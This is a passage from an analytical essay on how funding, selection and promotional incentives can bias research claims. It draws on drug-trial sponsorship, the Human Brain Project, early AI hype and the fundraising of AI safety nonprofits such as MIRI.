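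These results suggest that a common defence of a researcher's independence, that she owns no shares in the company she works for, is weaker than it sounds, because she still has an employer and colleagues. The same applies to someone on a fixed salary at an AI safety organisation. It is less clear whether loyalty would push an employee of a frontier lab towards hope or fear about AI, since the leaders of some labs both promote AI and warn about it.

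### Company money in drug trials

Medicine has much better data than AI on how funding affects research, because many different sponsors have tested similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and four colleagues, pooled evidence from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane specialises in summarising medical research.

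Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 63 or 64 out of 100 company-sponsored ones did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence moderate for results and low for conclusions. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often. The usual checks for bad methods did not explain the difference, and the sponsored studies were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment.

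Some of the difference could be innocent, because companies may choose to sponsor drugs that work. To account for this, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs in the study, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved.

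Most of this effect came from selective publication. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Leaving disappointing results unpublished is enough to produce the effect, even if no scientist lies or is deceived.

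The effect doesn't always favour the sponsor's product. A review of animal studies of statins, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, found larger benefits in studies without company money. One possible reason is that companies want to find out whether a drug fails before paying for expensive human trials.

The drug results apply only in part to AI. They are good evidence that funding can bias a body of research even when each study looks sound. But a drug company clearly wants its drug to work, while a frontier lab may want customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it is safe. The size of the effect doesn't carry over either, because there is no comparable set of trials on human extinction. Within medicine, findings about harms are the closest parallel to AI danger, but the evidence on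 them is the weakest. Only four papers in the Cochrane review compared such findings, and their combined result was compatible with a large effect in either direction.

The closest match in AI is probably a company that tests its own model for dangerous behaviour and then decides which results to publish. Registering those tests in advance would make sense for the same reason it does for drug trials.

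### How selection can mislead without anyone exaggerating

Funders can also shape a field by choosing whom to support. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown suspected that suppressing irregular heartbeats could prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs might be dangerous. His group wanted to judge the drugs by whether patients died, which takes years to find out. More enthusiastic researchers, such as Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks.

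Drug companies funded the enthusiasts. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he began working with industry, so in this respect he was like Carla. But the money helped researchers like him publish a great deal and gain influence, and their way of measuring success became the standard. When Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, found signs of deadly side effects, companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial eventually showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly far more.

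Holman and Bruner also simulated a community of 20 honest researchers whose methods differed. A company gave extra resources to those whose methods happened to favor its drug, and newcomers tended to learn their methods from the most productive researchers. The community became less likely to settle on the better treatment. Independent grants could make this problem worse if they went to the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make those researchers productive.

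Selection can work through opinions as well as methods. Suppose that of 1,000 sincere AI researchers, 700 put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 200 at 10% and 100 at 40%, for a mean of 6.7%. More worried people are more likely to go into safety work, so suppose that 1% of the first group do so, 10% of the second and 50% of the third. The mean estimate of those 77 people is (7 × 1% + 20 × 10% + 50 × 40%) ÷ 77, or about 29%.

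Now suppose that other researchers join companies because they expect AI to go well, and that 20%, 10% and 2% of the same three groups do this. The results look like this:

| Honest estimate of the risk | Whole field | Enter safety work | Join a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 140 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 77 | 162 |
| Mean estimate | 6.7% | 28.7% | 2.6% |

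The safety researchers' average is eleven times the company researchers' average, even though nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind. Researchers in each group would also find that most of their colleagues agree with them, which might make the other group look dishonest.

The distortion is easier to notice among the worried researchers. Their average estimate is 22 percentage points above the field's average of 6.7%, while the optimists' is only 4 points below it, because an estimate can't go below zero. A journalist who interviewed only safety researchers would get a startling number, while interviewing only company researchers would produce one that sounded unremarkable, even though it was less than half the field's average.

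These figures are invented, and real careers are messier. Some people join frontier labs because they are frightened of AI, and student programmes recruit people whose opinions are still forming. The calculation also doesn't show that 6.7% is the right answer, since the people at 40% might have entered safety work because they had studied the subject closely and found something the others had missed.

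There is some evidence on whether company money or selection better explains the labs' warnings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they ran AI companies, and that many started before they had any job in AI. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. He concludes that stories about a plot to boost the companies' shares are "clearly false".

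The early warnings are strong evidence that the companies' leaders did not invent their fears to sell shares, and fit Carla much better than Ann. But they don't rule out a milder influence, since someone who was sincerely worried from the start can become more worried, or at least more outspoken, as the rewards grow.

### Praise and consistency

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, thinks money and approval often change what people say about AI danger. In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2024), a letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, he lists several direct incentives to frighten people about AI, such as attracting investors and persuading governments to burden competitors. He has also seen people begin with mild statements about danger, receive attention or praise, and gradually become more alarmist. He argues that after a few steps they feel obliged to stay consistent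 with what they have already said.

This account is plausible and resembles Chen and Gesche's explanation of why their advisers stuck to bad advice. It also doesn't depend on money, so it could apply to the many people who receive praise but have no shares or grants at stake. But Ng offers his own observations and no data. AI also improved rapidly during the period he describes, so people who were paying attention might have become more alarmed without any applause.

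The same mechanism can also lead researchers to dismiss danger. A researcher who calls one warning overblown may get grateful messages from engineers who are tired of hearing that their work is dangerous. The researcher may then call the next warning "nonsense", and after a few years would be embarrassed to admit that one of the warnings had merit.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng dismissed the warnings in September 2026 much as he had at a US Senate forum in 2023. He may have been right both times, or he may feel the pull of consistency that he describes in others, and his record doesn't show which. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, went further that month. According to Hong (2026), in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday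 at 0% and suggested that those who warn of one have hidden motives. Ng is more careful about motives. He writes that any particular person's are hard to guess, says openly that he strongly favours the AI community and open source, and prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found in experiments that people distrust experts who keep giving the same advice, because they seem biased, but also distrust experts who revise their advice, because they seem to have known little to begin with. An expert who has spent ten years warning about AI, or dismissing the warnings, may therefore lose some trust whether they keep their position or change it.

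One could look for escalation by comparing how warners and sceptics respond to the same news over time. If a new result makes AI look more dangerous, both should become more worried, even if they started far apart. If the warners grow more alarmed while the sceptics grow more dismissive, at least one side is probably responding to something other than the evidence.

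## Grant competition and the promise to build a brain

In 2010 the European Commission announced a contest in which a few winners would each get about €1 billion over ten years. Grants are usually much smaller, and applicants who lose can try again the next year. One winner was the Human Brain Project, whose founder had said he could build a human brain in a computer within a decade. The project ended in 2023 without building one.

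### Why a very large prize favours the boldest promise

A contest like this can select an unrealistic promise even if every applicant is honest. Suppose six teams want to solve a problem that will take 30 years. Their sincere estimates are 10, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 50 years, which average 30. A jury that wants results soon will pick the team that said 10. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

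A team can also lose such a contest by being honest. If it believes that building a brain will take 25 years, it can guess that a rival will promise one in 10, and it gets nothing for coming third. If the same money were split into a thousand grants, a cautious team could lose several times and still support itself.

Specialists on the jury might notice that building a brain in 10 years is implausible. Jurors from other fields are less able to judge the timeline, and will probably give more weight to the size of the promise and the applicant's reputation. The applicant is also protected because the results aren't due until years after the funding starts.

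### Counting promotional words

The best data on how applicants promote their work come from ordinary grants. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined the summaries of 901,717 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2020. They found 139 adjectives, including "novel", "groundbreaking" and "transformative", that had become more or less common and that a writer could delete or replace with a neutral word without losing information. Of these, 130 had become more common. The share of summaries containing at least one of the 139 rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020.

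Applicants used no more adjectives overall in 2020 than in 1985, but they chose more flattering ones. An average-length summary had nearly three more promotional words in 2020. Some of these words may mean less than they used to. "Novel" appeared in 36% of the 2020 summaries and may by then have meant little more than "new".

Millar and colleagues saw only successful applications, so they could not tell whether promotional words helped. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, studied both successful and rejected applications: 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish donor, and 3,210 that researchers at one American university had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). After adjusting for factors such as the applicant's age and publication record, they estimated that a Novo Nordisk proposal had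 an 11% chance of funding with very few promotional words and a 21% chance with the most.

This effect is smaller than it sounds, because few proposals are at either extreme. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which covers the medical proposals, reports that promotional words made up 1.02% of the text in funded Novo Nordisk applications and 0.98% in rejected ones, a difference of about one word in a proposal of average length. The applicants' track records explained much more of who got funded.

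It is also unclear whether the words cause the success. Several other explanations are possible:

- **Better ideas.** Proposals with more promotional words also scored higher on a measure of novelty, based on whether they cited unusual combinations of earlier work. But this score did not predict funding at Novo Nordisk, so novelty of that kind can't explain the link. Some other kind of quality might, since the funded projects with more promotional words went on to publish in more prominent journals.
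- **Better preparation.** Applicants who get help from a good grant office may end up with both a stronger plan and more enthusiastic prose.
- **Following instructions.** In a second 2022 paper, also called *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, Millar and colleagues found 138 of the 139 words in NIH's own calls for proposals. Their frequency there rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. An applicant who writes "impactful" may simply be answering a call that asked for impact.

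In an experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, but they used a language model to score how positive each version sounded. "Revolutionary" predictably sounds more positive than "different". A convincing test would randomly assign reviewers different versions of the same proposal and compare which ones they wanted to fund.

Promotional language doesn't always help an application. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, studied 2.7 million American patent applications and found that those with the most promotional words were 5.5 percentage points less likely to succeed than similar ones with the fewest, though the study can't prove that the wording caused the difference. Such language would probably work better on grant reviewers, because they have to judge something that doesn't exist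 yet, while patent examiners compare an invention with existing ones.

Ordinary grant review may reward similarity to recently funded work as well as enthusiasm. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that NIH and NSF proposals with more AI-written text were closer in content to what each agency had recently funded. At NIH they were also about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding, but at NSF there was no clear difference.

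Word counts are a poor measure of exaggeration. The list of 139 words includes "accurate" and "international", which are often just true. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said of building a human brain, "We can do it within 10 years", and none of those words is on the list.

### Blue Brain and the ten-year promise

Markram worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. In 2005 he started the Blue Brain Project there with IBM, which contributed a supercomputer. The project aimed to simulate a neocortical column, a small block of a rat's brain. His team recorded the shapes and electrical behaviour of real neurons, built digital models of them, and worked out where their branches would touch. They then used equations to simulate the signals passing between the model neurons.

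He presented this work in a 2009 TED talk, *A brain in a supercomputer*, and said he was scaling it up to the human brain. The benefits he listed were understanding ourselves, replacing some animal experiments, and finding treatments for mental disorders, which he said affected two billion people. He ended by saying that "we can do it within 10 years" and that "if we do succeed" he would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience.

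Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, a 2015 investigation by the journalist Stefan Theil, quotes Markram on the ten years and the hologram but leaves out his "if". This is a little unfair, because he did allow for failure, though he put no condition on the claim that ten years would be enough.

The talk gave reasons to doubt that. Markram said that simulating one neuron took about one laptop's computing power, and that his column needed 10,000 laptops' worth. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 8.6 million times as many as the column. Supercomputers were getting roughly a thousand times faster each decade. A larger machine and more efficient software would have closed some of the remaining gap, but he needed large gains from both.

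Markram told the audience that a handful of equations was enough to simulate the activity of the neocortex, and that he needed "a very big computer". Many neuroscientists thought computing power was a smaller problem than not knowing what to put into the computer. In Nautilus' *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures* (2015), Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science pointed out that scientists had no complete model even of a worm with 302 neurons, although they had mapped its connections by 1986.

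Markram's promise therefore went well beyond the evidence he had in 2009, so it was an exaggeration regardless of how things turned out. He was probably sincere. He has an autistic son, and told The Guardian that he wanted to step inside a simulation of his son's brain and see the world as his son does. Theil reports that, by all accounts, Markram was earnestly trying to do good science.

### How the promise won

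The Commission called for proposals in July 2010. It wanted "flagship" projects that would help Europe catch up with the United States in computing and other technologies, so the programme served industrial policy as well as science. During the competition, Markram (2012) made his case in Scientific American. The summary printed with the article suggested that by 2020 digital brains might represent "a single brain cell or even the whole brain".

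Six projects reached the final. According to Theil, a jury of 25 experts chose the two winners, and at least one juror was a neuroscientist. The Commission never published the jurors' names, and said secrecy protected them from repercussions. In January 2013 it announced that the Human Brain Project had won, along with a project on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick.

Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told Theil that Markram had told the funders "exactly what they wanted to hear". He described meetings in which someone would ask for a more exciting write-up, the promises would grow, and "everyone starts repeating it, even the scientists". Ebell had a reason to blame his predecessors and the funders, because he had to fix the problems they left. But his account also reflects badly on his own project, which makes it more believable.

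Scientists who doubted the promise had reasons to go along with it. Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent, two neuroscientists who later criticised the project, had both signed up. They explain in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014) that such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again, so people joined even if they disagreed with "certain promises used to sell it", trusting that the details would take shape later. Joining was reasonable for each laboratory, but it meant that many of the people best placed to object had already signed the proposal by the time the jury met.

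### The revolt

The project began in October 2013. In 2014 its executive committee, made up of Markram and two colleagues, decided to drop the project's work on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour. The decision pushed out 18 laboratories.

On 7 July 2014 the Commission received an open letter by Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014) reports that 154 neuroscientists had signed it. The number later passed 800. The signatories wrote that the project was too narrow in its approach and likely to miss its goals. They asked for a transparent review, and for the money to go to other neuroscience if the review could not meet their conditions. If the Commission refused, they would boycott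 the "partnering projects" that were supposed to bring in about half of the budget.

The project's leaders replied that they were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to talk, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The Commission defended the project's right to set its own scope but agreed to examine how it was managed, Science|Business reported in *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014). The leaders later argued that critics had misunderstood the project, which they said was about technology and used the simulation merely as a tool for organising data. Nautilus found this hard to reconcile with the publicity that had won support for the idea.

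A mediation committee of 27 scientists then heard both sides. (Theil writes that Markram started the mediation, while Research Professional News reports that the Commission requested it.) All but two members sided with the critics on almost every point. They blamed the project for raising "unrealistic expectations" about understanding the brain and treating its diseases. They also found that board members had awarded money to their own projects, and that Markram sat on every board meant to advise him.

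The project's board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). The mediators did not publish their findings until March. The project restored cognitive neuroscience, made its groups compete again for funding, and moved towards building data tools that did not depend on simulating a whole brain.

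### What Europe paid for and what it got

The EU was to pay only about half of the €1 billion. Under the plan that the open letter describes, it would contribute about €50 million a year and partners, mostly national funding bodies, would provide about the same. Scientific American's 2023 retrospective, *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, gives the final total as €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. The EU thus paid around four-fifths of its planned half, and the other funders paid around two-fifths of theirs.

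Around 500 scientists worked on the project and published thousands of papers. They made detailed three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions and identified six regions that nobody had described before. They also built personalised computer models of patients' brains. A trial with 356 people at 11 French hospitals was designed to test whether these models can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. Much of the data and software is now available through EBRAINS, an online research platform the project created.

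One of the most detailed products was a digital map of part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, with about 5 million neurons. A human brain has roughly 17,000 times as many. Even a complete map of its neurons would not have been the working brain Markram described in 2009.

The project's defenders think it is a mistake to judge it by that promise. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* summarises an assessment, published by the Commission in 2024, in which independent experts concluded that the project had advanced the understanding of the brain and had a "transformative impact" on several fields. Thomas Skordas, a senior Commission official, said that when the project started hardly anyone believed in using big data or supercomputers to simulate the brain's functions. On this view, the ambitious goal brought together people who would otherwise have worked apart, and they produced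 useful things while pursuing it.

The experts may well be right about the science, although the Commission was assessing its own investment and the summary comes from the project's successor. But the defence leaves out what else €607 million could have bought. Fred Wolf, a neurophysicist who left after signing the open letter, said he would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project but did not see one. Frégnac complained that he saw only "bits of the brain". It is hard to say who is right because nobody knows what the same scientists would have done with a few thousand ordinary grants.

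### Did the funders want the promise?

Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". Theil puts most of the blame on the Commission. He argues that officials had a huge budget to justify and focused more on the economic and political benefits than on whether the plan could work.

American politicians seem to have similar tastes. Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Theil that members of Congress "always want to know what the new idea is" and don't want to pay for more of the same. Yet the American BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama announced in 2013, avoided most of the European project's trouble. When neuroscientists objected to it, officials paused, asked 15 leading researchers to hold public workshops, and ended up with a programme to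 develop better tools for measuring the brain. Many teams then competed for grants, so the programme didn't depend on any one vision being right.

The graphene project is the best evidence that the contest alone wasn't to blame. It won in the same competition and caused little controversy. Its researchers wanted to find commercial uses for a material that already existed, and they shared control more widely. The jury was evidently willing to fund a goal that people knew how to pursue, but it apparently couldn't distinguish that kind of goal from one that depended on discoveries nobody had made.

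The Commission kept one useful safeguard by releasing the money in four phases. The open letter arrived before the second phase, when the signatories still had something to bargain over. They would have had much less influence if the whole sum had gone out in 2013.

### Hugo de Garis, who promised brains and predicted a war

Markram promised benefits, while the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis spent two decades promising artificial brains and warning that they would lead to a terrible war.

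His method was to evolve small neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells. A computer would generate many networks at random, keep those that did best at a simple task, alter them slightly and repeat. Human designers would then connect thousands of the winners into a brain. He tried this in three countries:

| Where and when | Promise | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
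| ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, 1993–2000 | a billion-neuron brain by 2001, to control a robot kitten | unclear | a special-purpose computer and some small networks for simple tasks, but no brain for the kitten |
| Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, 2000–2001 | a working artificial brain using the same kind of computer | about $1 million from the regional government | Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001, with the brain unfinished |
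| Xiamen University, China, 2008–2010 | a brain of more than 10,000 networks by 2011, to control a robot | 10.5 million yuan planned, about $1.5 million | de Garis retired in 2010 without completing it |

His group in Japan evolved networks that could do things like tell a horizontal line from random noise. Like Markram, he planned to build a brain by adding more of what he already had. Igor Aleksander, a British specialist in neural networks, objected that the small size of the networks was not what made the hard problems of intelligence hard. Markram's critics would later say much the same about computing power.

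In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted that later this century people would fight over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that billions would die. He openly admitted he was torn, but he mostly sided with those who wanted to build the machines and kept trying to build them himself.

There is little sign that de Garis's warning of a war over godlike machines brought him grants. His funders were paying for robot controllers and unusual computers, while the warning got him onto television. The warning and his promise to build a brain did support each other, because anyone who feared such a war had to believe the machines were possible, and he was offering to make an early version. His belief that artificial brains were within reach seems to have led him both to exaggerate what he could deliver and to worry about the result.

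His failure to build an artificial brain by 2001 or 2011 is weak evidence about whether his warning was right, because he predicted that the war would come decades later and did not say that he personally would have to build the machines.

### From the perceptron to the Lighthill report

The US Navy made a similar promise about artificial intelligence in July 1958, when it showed reporters the perceptron, a simple neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed with Navy funding. Running on a large IBM computer, the perceptron had learned after about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The promise came from the funder itself, so the press was not solely responsible for the exaggeration.

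During the 1960s the main patron of American AI research was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). It gave a few laboratories millions of dollars a year and let their leaders decide how to spend it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a student at Stanford in the 1970s, later described "a web of increasing exaggeration" to the writer Daniel Crevier. Researchers had promised the agency too much and delivered less, he said, but they felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more.

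Moravec was describing how a laboratory's promises can rise but not easily fall. Suppose a laboratory promises 10 units of progress and delivers 4. An honest second proposal would promise about 4, but the laboratory would then be admitting that its first proposal was wrong, and a rival could easily offer 10. So the laboratory promises 12, and the gap between promise and delivery grows from 6 to 8 even if it delivers 4 again. Ordinary grants can produce the same result as a single huge contest if the applicant has to keep going back to the same funder.

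In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he concluded that no part of AI had yet had "the major impact that was then promised", and he was especially critical of attempts to build general-purpose robots. One of his main reasons was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. AI researchers complained that he was an outsider who had misunderstood their work. The council nevertheless cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities.

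American funding fell in the same years, partly because of broken promises. Another reason was the Mansfield Amendment, a 1969 law that limited the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military purpose. This would have threatened open-ended AI work even if the field's leaders had promised less. The cuts became known as an AI winter, and the fear of another one still affects what some researchers say.

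The perceptron's reputation has since recovered. Today's language models are also neural networks, and they can talk, see and write. The Navy was roughly right about much of the list but about sixty years too early, so an official expecting results in the 1960s would still have been disappointed.

### Who pays for exaggerating

Markram lost his place in the project's leadership about two years after winning the award, but the penalty was limited because the Swiss government kept funding Blue Brain until the end of 2024. De Garis missed his deadline in Japan but still found new money in Belgium and China, where funders may have known or cared less about the earlier failure.

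The Commission was slow to penalise anybody. Its review demanded changes in early 2015, but only after the open letter. Most of the pressure came from other neuroscientists, who had tolerated the ten-year promise for five years even though many had doubted it from the start. They protested in large numbers after the executive committee cut 18 laboratories from the project, so exaggeration alone would probably not have forced anyone out. The national agencies, which had never chosen the project, also withheld much of the money they were expected to contribute.

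In the 1970s the punishment was broader and less fair. The British cuts hurt careful researchers as well as careless ones, along with students who had still been at school when older researchers made the promises. An applicant who exaggerates gets the grant now, while much of the harm falls on other people years later. Funders could change this by comparing what applicants promised last time with what they delivered. By 2013 the Commission could have checked Markram's progress on simulating a rat's brain. Eight years into that project, Blue Brain, he had yet to publish a comprehensive account of its results in a peer-reviewed journal.

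## How AI safety organisations raise money

Unlike Henry Markram, who raised money by promising something wonderful, an AI safety organisation has to persuade donors that something terrible could happen and that its work makes this less likely. If the danger turned out to be small, the staff would presumably be relieved, but they would also lose their jobs.

Thomas Dietterich, the AI researcher who declined to answer the AI Impacts survey, thinks there is reason to distrust organisations devoted to existential risk, since they can raise money only while donors think the risk is serious. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, went much further. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors and the nonprofits they fund.

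Dietterich's point does not establish Sacks's, because an incentive to exaggerate could affect what nonprofits publish without explaining why millions of people who have never heard of them dislike AI. Sacks also had his own interests, as a technology investor and a member of a government that wanted AI built quickly. Still, the nonprofits' incentive to exaggerate is real, and appeals to donors are a good place to look for its effects.

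### Eight lives per dollar

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. He originally wanted to build superintelligent AI as soon as possible, but became worried about its dangers over the next few years.

At the institute's 2009 conference, one of its researchers, Anna Salamon, presented a rough estimate that donations could save about 800 lives per $100. Good global health charities need several thousand dollars to save one life.

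A figure like Salamon's eight lives per dollar is easy to produce. There are now about 8 billion people, so if $1 million lowers the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves 8 million lives on average, or eight per dollar. Nobody can measure an effect that small, but the stakes are so large that the donation would look worthwhile even if the estimate were far too high. If the true effect were a thousand times smaller, it would still save a life for every $125. Salamon called her calculation rough, but a donor who took it seriously would have been relying on a number with almost no evidence behind it.

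Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this way of reasoning. In a 2011 essay he argued that donors should combine a charity's estimate with what they already know about charities, and give less weight to whichever is more uncertain. Suppose a donor thinks a typical gift does 1 unit of good, give or take 1, and a charity claims 1,000 units, give or take 1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, each number gets a weight of one divided by its error squared:

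(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.000001) ÷ (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

The charity's enormous claim barely changes the donor's mind, largely because the donor assumes from the start that the quality of charities follows a bell curve, which makes extraordinarily good ones practically impossible. A donor who thinks a few charities are thousands of times better than average should take the claim more seriously.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. He thought its picture of the future depended on too many specific assumptions, and that it had neglected the possibility of building AI as a tool, like a map program that suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He also found the organisation unimpressive, with few endorsements from experts and little to show for its work.

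The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted much of the criticism of how it had been run and said it was improving. Yudkowsky replied to the point about tools, arguing that a program that only recommends plans can still be dangerous if people can't tell what the plans would do.

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell, and wrote in 2016 that he had come to take the risks of AI much more seriously. Muehlhauser went to work for him. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year, despite strong reservations about its research, and more than $14 million in total by 2020. This doesn't fit well with the theory that money creates the belief in danger, because Karnofsky was the funder and had no need to flatter a small nonprofit that was asking him for money.

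### What MIRI tells donors now

MIRI has become much less optimistic about its own work. In a January 2024 strategy update, it told supporters that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It began trying instead to persuade the public and governments to stop the race to build superintelligent AI, but did not claim that this would probably work either.

At the end of 2025, MIRI sought $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing", an admission few charities would volunteer to prospective donors.

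Yudkowsky's public statements became much bleaker in 2021 and 2022, when MIRI had healthy reserves and wasn't running fundraisers. If MIRI were exaggerating mainly for money, one would expect its warnings to get louder when it needed cash, and to come with a confident solution. MIRI may still overstate the danger, since sincere people can be wrong and can talk themselves into a belief. Admitting that it will probably fail also hurts MIRI's fundraising less than it would hurt most charities', because a donor who multiplies a tiny chance of success by 8 billion lives may still decide to give.

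Another appeal better fits the charge that funding incentives shape public claims about AI danger. AIGSI × AISGF, a pair of linked nonprofits, offer donors evidence that they can change people's minds. Under the heading "Automated x-risk-pilling", they describe a chatbot that argues that AI might kill everyone. Users rate how far it changed their minds on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average is just under 5.

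This measures persuasion in only one direction. If the chatbot sensibly talked a user down from a p(doom) of 90% to 20%, that result would not help the groups raise money. The people who answer are probably also more open to the argument than those who close the window. The groups may sincerely believe everything the chatbot tells people, but donors who reward them for changing minds are paying for alarm whether or not it is accurate.

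### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including just over $200 million from other donors.

Much of Coefficient Giving's money goes to causes unrelated to AI. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organisation has given away $7 billion so far and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, including large sums for global health and farm animals. In July it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*.

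These numbers are hard to reconcile with Manifund's estimate that Coefficient will provide more than half of the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026, or at least $925 million. If the whole GiveWell gift counts towards this year's $2 billion, giving that much to AI safety would leave only about $75 million for farm animals and everything else. Manifund's estimate may be too high, or Coefficient may be counting the gift differently. Coefficient is still clearly the largest donor in the field.

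The other large donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Sam Bankman-Fried was another until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reports that he gave $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, and that FTX's new managers later looked into recovering the money.

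Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology and the media, has spent years mapping this network, and Sacks relied on her work. Fortune reported in November 2025 that she had traced more than $1 billion from a handful of donors. By October 2026, the total on her map had reached $2.879 billion.

Her work is useful because it shows the same few names behind organisations that look independent. But the earlier total covered efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, so it counted both laboratory experiments on whether a model deceives its users and campaigns for a moratorium. A critic who wants to know how much donors spend on frightening people would need to separate the two. To judge who is winning the argument, one would also need the other side's spending, including what AI companies spend on politics. A list of grants also can't show whether recipients changed their views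 or held them all along.

Some tallies are much worse. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* discusses a New York Post article, based on a report by the Bull Moose Project, that put spending by "doomers" at $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy reasonably calls the article deceptive. By the report's own count, only $611 million, about a tenth of the total, had gone to political candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations combined. A network centred on Coefficient will have spent billions on other causes, such as fighting malaria and getting hens out of cages.

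### What one funder can do to a small field

A dominant funder can shape a field without telling anybody what to conclude, because researchers know that the same funder will review their next grant application.

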